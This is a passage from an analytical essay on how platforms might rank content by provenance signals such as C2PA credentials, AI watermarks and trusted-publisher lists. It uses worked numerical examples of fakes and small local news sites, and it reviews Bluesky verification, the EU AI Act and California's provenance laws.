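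The Microsoft team examined 60 combinations of results from signatures, watermarks and fingerprints (codes that identify similar-looking files). Only 20 gave high confidence, and all of those depended on a Content Credential that matched the file exactly. The analysis assumed that a company had generated and signed the picture on its secure servers. The system can therefore provide more confidence about an AI picture from a cooperative company than about a photograph taken somewhere with no phone signal.

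A trusted signer can also be captured, either because a thief steals a publisher's key or because a government takes over a public broadcaster that has been on the list for years. Suppose a list has 500 publishers, 1% of them are captured each year, and each takes two months to notice and remove. The list would then contain 0.8 captured signers on average, and at least one on more than half of all days. The broadcaster might never be removed, since its certificate is valid and it still publishes news. A ranking boost would then carry its propaganda further than an unsigned site's.

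### Making real pictures look fake

Young and colleagues use the term reversal attack for manipulating the signals so that real media looks synthetic or synthetic media looks real. In one of their examples, someone makes a trivial AI edit to a genuine photograph, and the editing tool accurately records that it used AI. A checking program that shows only "AI-modified" then gives people a reason to dismiss the photograph as fake.

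The dam employee's video would be an obvious target. If a copy with a minor AI edit circulated, the company could point to the copy's AI label and call the whole story a fabrication. A feed that demoted everything with an AI label would push the copy down. If the feed also treated near-identical videos alike, it would push down the original too, which would help the company suppress the story.

The Microsoft team's remedy is to show viewers the edited region beside a thumbnail of the original. A ranking could likewise ignore small edits if platforms stopped stripping the provenance record.

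A signature on the original is the best protection. Young and colleagues call it the only trustworthy defence against the claim that a real file is fake. Some people in broadcasting now see this as the main point of the technology. Kodera (2026), reporting for ITmedia News on a provenance summit held in Tokyo in October, writes that people once expected C2PA to expose fakes, but that the task now is to sign what is real. He adds that specialist news-editing programs don't support C2PA yet. Even apart from ranking, the local reporter has a reason to want a credential, because without one she may be unable to prove that her picture came first.

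### What each kind of ranking stops

The protection a platform gets depends on which signal it ranks by. The table applies when the platform reads the signals correctly and at least one signed page competes for the same search.

| Manipulation | Demote AI marks | Boost camera credentials | Boost listed publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI picture with its mark intact | Pushes it down | Pushes it down | Pushes it down |
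| AI picture from a generator that adds no mark | Misses it | Pushes it down | Pushes it down |
| Thousands of sites under one owner | Catches only marked content | Helps little, since one phone can sign for all of them | Pushes them down |
| Picture falsely bearing a known publisher's name | Misses it | Helps only if the picture is unsigned | Pushes it down |
| Real picture with a false caption | Misses it | May raise it | Pushes it down unless a listed publisher made the mistake |
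| Propaganda from a captured publisher | Misses it | May raise it | Raises it |

Boosting listed publishers stops the most manipulation, but a listing is also the mark that small sites have the most trouble getting. In nearly every row of the table, the boost works by preferring known organisations to unknown ones, whatever either has published. It protects readers from the fake flood site for the same reason it ranks the newspaper above the local site. Demoting content marked as AI-generated spares most small sources but stops little beyond the careless use of cooperative companies' tools.

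## How design choices change who loses

How much a provenance ranking harms honest sources and how well it protects readers both depend on how the platform turns the signal into a score. A harder version of the flood search, with four pages instead of three, shows how large the effect is.

The national newspaper, which has signed its pictures, scores 0.75 before provenance is counted, and the local site, which hasn't, scores 0.80. An unsigned fake scores 0.82 because it shows a dramatic bridge collapse. A second fake scores only 0.65, but it carries a trusted camera credential because its owner used a phone that signs its photos to photograph a generated picture on a screen.

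Suppose four results get 50%, 25%, 15% and 10% of the visits, in order of rank. If a filter leaves only two pages, the higher-ranked one gets two-thirds of the visits and the other gets one-third. These shares are invented, but attention does fall steeply down a page of results.

| Design | Resulting order | Local site's visits | Visits to both fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weight on provenance | Unsigned fake 0.82, local site 0.80, newspaper 0.75, signed fake 0.65 | 25% | 60% |
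| Add 0.10 to signed pages | Newspaper 0.85, unsigned fake 0.82, local site 0.80, signed fake 0.75 | 15% | 35% |
| Admit only signed pages | Newspaper 0.75, signed fake 0.65 | 0% | 33% |
| Subtract 0.10 for an AI watermark, and the unsigned fake has one | Local site 0.80, newspaper 0.75, unsigned fake 0.72, signed fake 0.65 | 50% | 25% |
| Subtract 0.10 for an AI watermark, and the unsigned fake has none | Unsigned fake 0.82, local site 0.80, newspaper 0.75, signed fake 0.65 | 25% | 60% |
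| Add 0.10 to signed pages, and the local site now has a credential | Local site 0.90, newspaper 0.85, unsigned fake 0.82, signed fake 0.75 | 50% | 25% |

The boost lifts the newspaper above the unsigned fake but leaves the local site below both. The newspaper's share of visits rises from 15% to 50%. Of those 35 percentage points, 25 come from the fakes and 10 from the local site.

Changing the size of the boost doesn't avoid this. The newspaper starts 0.05 behind the local site and 0.07 behind the unsigned fake, so any boost big enough to lift it above the fake also lifts it above the local site. A boost of 0.06 would only do harm, because the newspaper would overtake the local site and still trail the fake. A boost of 0.20 would be worse, because the signed fake would rise to 0.85 and overtake both unsigned pages.

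The filter does badly even at its main purpose. It removes both the local site and the unsigned fake, which moves the signed fake from last place to second. Fakes still get a third of the visits, barely less than under the boost. If nobody had wrongly obtained a credential, the newspaper would get every visit, so the case for a filter depends on the certifier making almost no mistakes.

Demotion treats the local site best, but how well it limits fakes depends on how often the unsigned fake keeps its watermark. If the watermark survives in a share m of cases, the fakes get 60 − 35m percent of the visits on average. That is lower than the 35% they get under the boost only when m is above about 71%. If watermarks survived only as often as social platforms label deepfakes, about one time in three, the fakes would get about 48%.

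Giving the local site a credential does more than any adjustment to the weights, because both honest pages then rank above both fakes. It also lets the platform use a much smaller boost. A boost of 0.03 would put the local site first, at 0.83 against the fake's 0.82, but when only the newspaper had a credential, the boost had to exceed 0.07 to put any honest page on top. A platform that wants to keep the boost small therefore has its own reason to help small sites sign, and a publisher's mark in particular is hard for them to get without help.

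### Demotion rewards people who hide

Demoting content marked as AI-generated also gives people a reason to remove the mark. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal*, model a platform that asks creators to label AI content and punishes those it catches hiding it. Viewers value labelled content less, and they value a creator's content even less if the platform exposes the concealment. Detection is imperfect, so each creator has to decide whether hiding is worth the risk.

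In a simplified version, suppose the label costs a creator 20% of their revenue and getting caught without it costs 50%. Leaving it off pays if the platform catches fewer than 40% of cases. If the platform demotes labelled work more, so that the label costs 40%, leaving it off pays unless the platform catches at least 80%. Wu and his co-authors cite evidence that even the best detectors are often less than 80% accurate.

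In the full model, a disclosure rule is worth having only when AI content is moderately good and moderately cheap to make. If the content is poor, the rule mostly discourages people from using AI and doesn't improve what viewers see. If the content is very good, the rule holds back good work. Creators as a group earn less under disclosure, even when the platform earns more.

The owner of the fake flood site is harder to deter than the creators in this model, because he or she can abandon a punished name and start again under a new one. The penalty works on a video-maker who has a following to lose. The people who leave the mark on and accept the demotion would mostly be honest.

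### Asking about origin only when it matters

A platform could apply the provenance weight only to content whose origin matters, such as footage of a news event. A residents' page on stacking sandbags is just as useful without a camera credential, and so is an opinion column about the council's drainage budget. If 90 of the local site's 100 pages don't claim to show an event, the weight would apply only to the other 10.

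The other ten may well be the ones that keep the site alive, though. Strangers search for the town mostly during flood week, and the site's advantage over the newspaper then is that its reporter was on the riverbank. So this choice protects small sources everywhere except in the cases where good reporting would gain them the most.

It also requires someone to decide what counts as footage of an event. The easy way is to turn the boost on for all searches about breaking news, but that would raise a signed newspaper's commentary along with its pictures. Applying the boost to each picture would be fairer, since a credential covers a file and not the article around it. But then the owner of the fake site could drop the picture and just write that the bridge has collapsed.

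Even with these problems, a narrow rule seems better than a broad one, because there is no good argument for ranking an opinion column higher because it is signed.

### What it takes to be neutral about unsigned pages

A promise to treat unsigned content as neutral means little while signed pages get a bonus, because only relative scores matter. Real neutrality has to allow for how many sources of the same kind sign their work. One way is to set

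adjustment = boost × (1 if signed, otherwise 0 − share of similar sources that sign)

where the subtraction applies to both cases. Suppose 90% of large newspapers sign and 10% of small local sites do, and the boost is 0.10 again. The signed newspaper gains 0.10 × (1 − 0.9), or 0.01. The unsigned local site loses 0.10 × 0.1, also 0.01. The newspaper ends on 0.76 and the local site on 0.79, so the local site stays ahead.

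Under this rule, a credential would help the local site far more than it would help the newspaper. If the local site signed, it would gain 0.09 and lead with 0.89. Similarly, on eBay, a badge helped sellers most in categories where few others had one.

The objection is that the unsigned fake poses as a small local site and gets the same lenient treatment. Its score falls only to 0.81, and it stays in first place. The signed fake, also posing as a local site, gains 0.09, nine times what the newspaper gains for an honest signature. Neutrality spares the honest unsigned site because it doesn't distinguish that site from a dishonest one. A national chain could also abuse the groups by presenting each of its local editions as a small site.

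This rule would suit a platform that already had another way to catch fakes, but it would be a poor choice for one that relied on provenance to do so.

### Places kept for unknown sources

Another remedy keeps the boost but reserves some exposure for sources without a record. Pandey, Roy and colleagues, whose model showed how popular pages stay popular, similarly proposed adding a small amount of randomness to search rankings so that people would sometimes see undiscovered pages.

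If a search engine with the 0.10 boost puts a randomly chosen unsigned page first in one search out of ten, the local site and the unsigned fake are each placed first in half of those searches. The local site's share of visits rises from 15% to 16.75%, and the two fakes' combined share rises from 35% to 35.75%. The local site gains more because each time it is placed first, the unsigned fake drops a place.

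That gain is small and easily lost. If the fake site's owner enters nine sites in the draw, the local site wins only one reserved place in ten, and its gain shrinks from 1.75 points to 0.35. The draw therefore needs a limit of one ticket per person or organisation, which means the platform must check identities again. A personhood credential would be enough, and nobody would have to show that they are a publisher.

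An established newspaper could also take reserved places by opening a new page for the county, much as existing eBay sellers moved into new categories. To prevent this, the places would have to be reserved for new sources rather than new pages.

The harder objection is that, in an emergency, a search engine that deliberately shows unproven pages to one searcher in ten will sometimes send people towards a bridge that has washed out or away from one that is still standing. Reserved places make more sense in an ordinary week, when the local site is covering the school board. Readers who find the site then might remember it during a flood.

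### Several certifiers instead of one

Evidence from credit ratings suggests that adding certifiers can lower standards when clients choose among them. Whether that happens with provenance depends on how many approvals the ranking requires.

Suppose five independent bodies vouch for news sites. Each approves an honest small site half the time, because the site's paperwork is often incomplete, and approves a fake site 2% of the time.

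| Rule | Honest small site qualifies | Fake site qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 50% | 2% |
| Any one of five is enough | 97% | 9.6% |
| Two of five must agree | 81% | 0.4% |

Accepting any one approval nearly doubles the honest site's chance of approval and makes the fake's almost five times as high. Requiring two approvals out of five gives the honest site a better chance than a single certifier would, and the fake a worse one. The signed fake in the worked example passed one faulty check, and it would be much less likely to pass two.

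The figures in the last row hold only if the five bodies are independent, which means using different kinds of evidence. For example, a press association could read the site's output, a library could confirm that the reporter lives in the county, and a program could check who controls the domain. If all five consult the same company register, they will all accept a fraudulent site that is properly registered and reject the residents' blog, which has no registration. The local site also has to make up to five applications, which a newsroom of two would struggle to do.

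Publishing refusals would also help, because it would distinguish a site that applied to all five and got two approvals from one that applied to two and got both.

### Letting readers choose whom to trust

In each design so far, the platform decides which sources to trust. The alternative is to let readers decide. The social network Bluesky is the usual example, although it offers less choice than its admirers suggest.

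Since 2023, Bluesky users have been able to prove that they control a website by using its address as their username. More than 270,000 accounts had done this by April 2025, when Bluesky (2025) announced a second layer of verification. The company now gives a blue badge to accounts it considers authentic and notable, and it appoints "trusted verifiers" that can give badges to others. For example, the New York Times can verify its own journalists. Bluesky's moderators review each verification. Anyone can tap a badge to see who granted it, or hide all badges.

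Bluesky picks the verifiers, but readers can inspect them and ignore them. The badge is a label, and the announcement describes no effect on which posts people see.

However, anyone can read Bluesky's verification records without logging in. *Exploring the new Bluesky verification system* (anderegg.ca, 2025) presents a tool its developer built from these records to list every account a given verifier has vouched for. At the time, the magazine WIRED had verified 69 accounts. The post argues that if a verifier starts approving nonsense, people can at least see who it is and judge for themselves. Investors in rated bonds had nothing like this. Because the records are public, somebody could also build an app around a different set of verifiers.

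*The Power of Digital Provenance in the Age of AI*, a discussion on the forum of the privacy group Privacy Guides, contains both main objections. One participant compares C2PA with web browsers, where users can change which certificate authorities they trust but almost nobody does, and argues that society would then depend on "a bunch of preselected arbiters of truth". Another, from Privacy Guides itself, expects Bluesky to let The New York Times vouch for its staff but never to let a small organisation do the same.

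The second complaint was a prediction. Bluesky has since opened applications, and *ATmosphere Report*, a newsletter about the network, calls its notability guidelines quite broad. But the same issue reports that the next trusted verifiers Bluesky added were more news organisations.

The complaint about defaults is more serious. Suppose readers can add the county's emergency office as a certifier, and the office vouches for the local site. Readers who add the office see the local site first, and it gets 50% of their visits. Everyone else sees the ordinary boosted order, where the site gets 15%. The site's overall share rises to about 16% if 3% of readers add the office, and to 32.5% if half do.

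Three percent of strangers browsing their settings might plausibly add the office. Half is plausible only among residents, and only if they can add it with one click on a page they already use. A list that a library or a council could publish and people could subscribe to would therefore do more good than a settings menu. Some people would subscribe to lists run by fakers and get fakes, but the damage would stay mostly with them, whereas a bad entry on the platform's default list reaches everybody.

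### What the EU requires

No transparency law requires platforms to adopt any of these designs or forbids them from doing so. The EU's transparency duties, in Article 50 of its AI Act, apply to the companies that make AI systems and the organisations that use them.

Companies that offer AI systems, which the Act calls providers, must ensure people know when they are dealing with an AI and must mark generated or manipulated images, video, audio and text in a machine-readable form. Organisations that use AI professionally, called deployers, must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. These duties began on 2 August 2026, but generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking, according to Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me*.

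A search engine or social network that only passes on other people's content is neither a provider nor a deployer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) place it outside these duties but "strongly" encourage it to preserve the marks. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice would make any final ruling. One company can hold several roles, so Google must mark the pictures that Gemini makes, but Article 50 lets it ignore those marks when it ranks search results.

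Deployers don't have to label a text if a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. Munch (2026) explains in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that media companies can meet that condition with their existing editorial procedures under the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act. The newspaper already has such procedures, and the local reporter can qualify by checking her Polish translation and taking responsibility for it, though she may have to write down a procedure first.

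But this exception covers only the label that readers see, and the translation keeps its watermark. A search engine that demoted watermarked text would push down a story that needs no label under the Act.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, does regulate ranking, though lightly. It requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommendation systems in their terms and conditions. A platform that gave provenance a large weight in its feed would have to disclose this, so small publishers could at least find out why they had lost readers.

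### What California requires

California will require more of platforms from 1 January 2027, according to the text of the law in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026). Large platforms must detect provenance data attached to content, show users whether it identifies the content as AI-made or captured by a device, and let them inspect the details. They must not knowingly strip the data where keeping it is technically feasible. A large platform is one with more than two million monthly users, and the definition in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) includes search engines as well as social networks. The 2025 act set the penalty at $5,000 for each day of a violation, so a year-long violation would cost about $1.8 million, which is very little for a company the size of Google.

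None of this concerns the order of results. Senator Josh Becker, a sponsor of the state's transparency legislation, said in *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) that the goal is to give people better information and "isn't to tell people what to believe". In the four-page example, the newspaper's credential would be easy to inspect, but the unsigned fake would still rank first.

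SB 1000, signed on the same day as AB 2713, requires AI companies to put a hidden disclosure in generated images, video and audio, according to the text on CalMatters (2026). The disclosure must give the company's name, the system, the time and a unique identifier, and the company must offer a free tool for checking it. Text isn't covered, so California's rules create no mark that could count against the Polish translation. The earlier version applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users, but SB 1000 removed that threshold, so a tiny developer now has the same duties as OpenAI. This is a small example of a provenance rule that burdens newcomers most, in this case among AI companies.

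The law requires platforms to show the name of the AI system or camera behind a picture, but it doesn't require them to show personal information. This gives the camera's mark more prominence than the photographer's identity, which should suit the local reporter.

From 2028, makers of phones and cameras must also build this kind of disclosure into new models sold in the state and switch it on by default. A California Legislature analysis overstates the scheme when it describes AI companies as disclosing that their content is "fake" and device makers as disclosing that theirs is "real". The signed fake in the worked example is a photograph of a screen, and it would carry the "real" mark.

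These duties will change the inputs to a ranking, though they don't regulate the ranking itself. Once new phones sign pictures by default, the local reporter won't have to apply to anyone to get the credential that put her first in the worked example. As more pictures are signed and platforms stop deleting the signatures, an unsigned picture from an old phone will look more suspicious. A search engine that has had to build software to read credentials for display will have done most of the work needed to rank by them.
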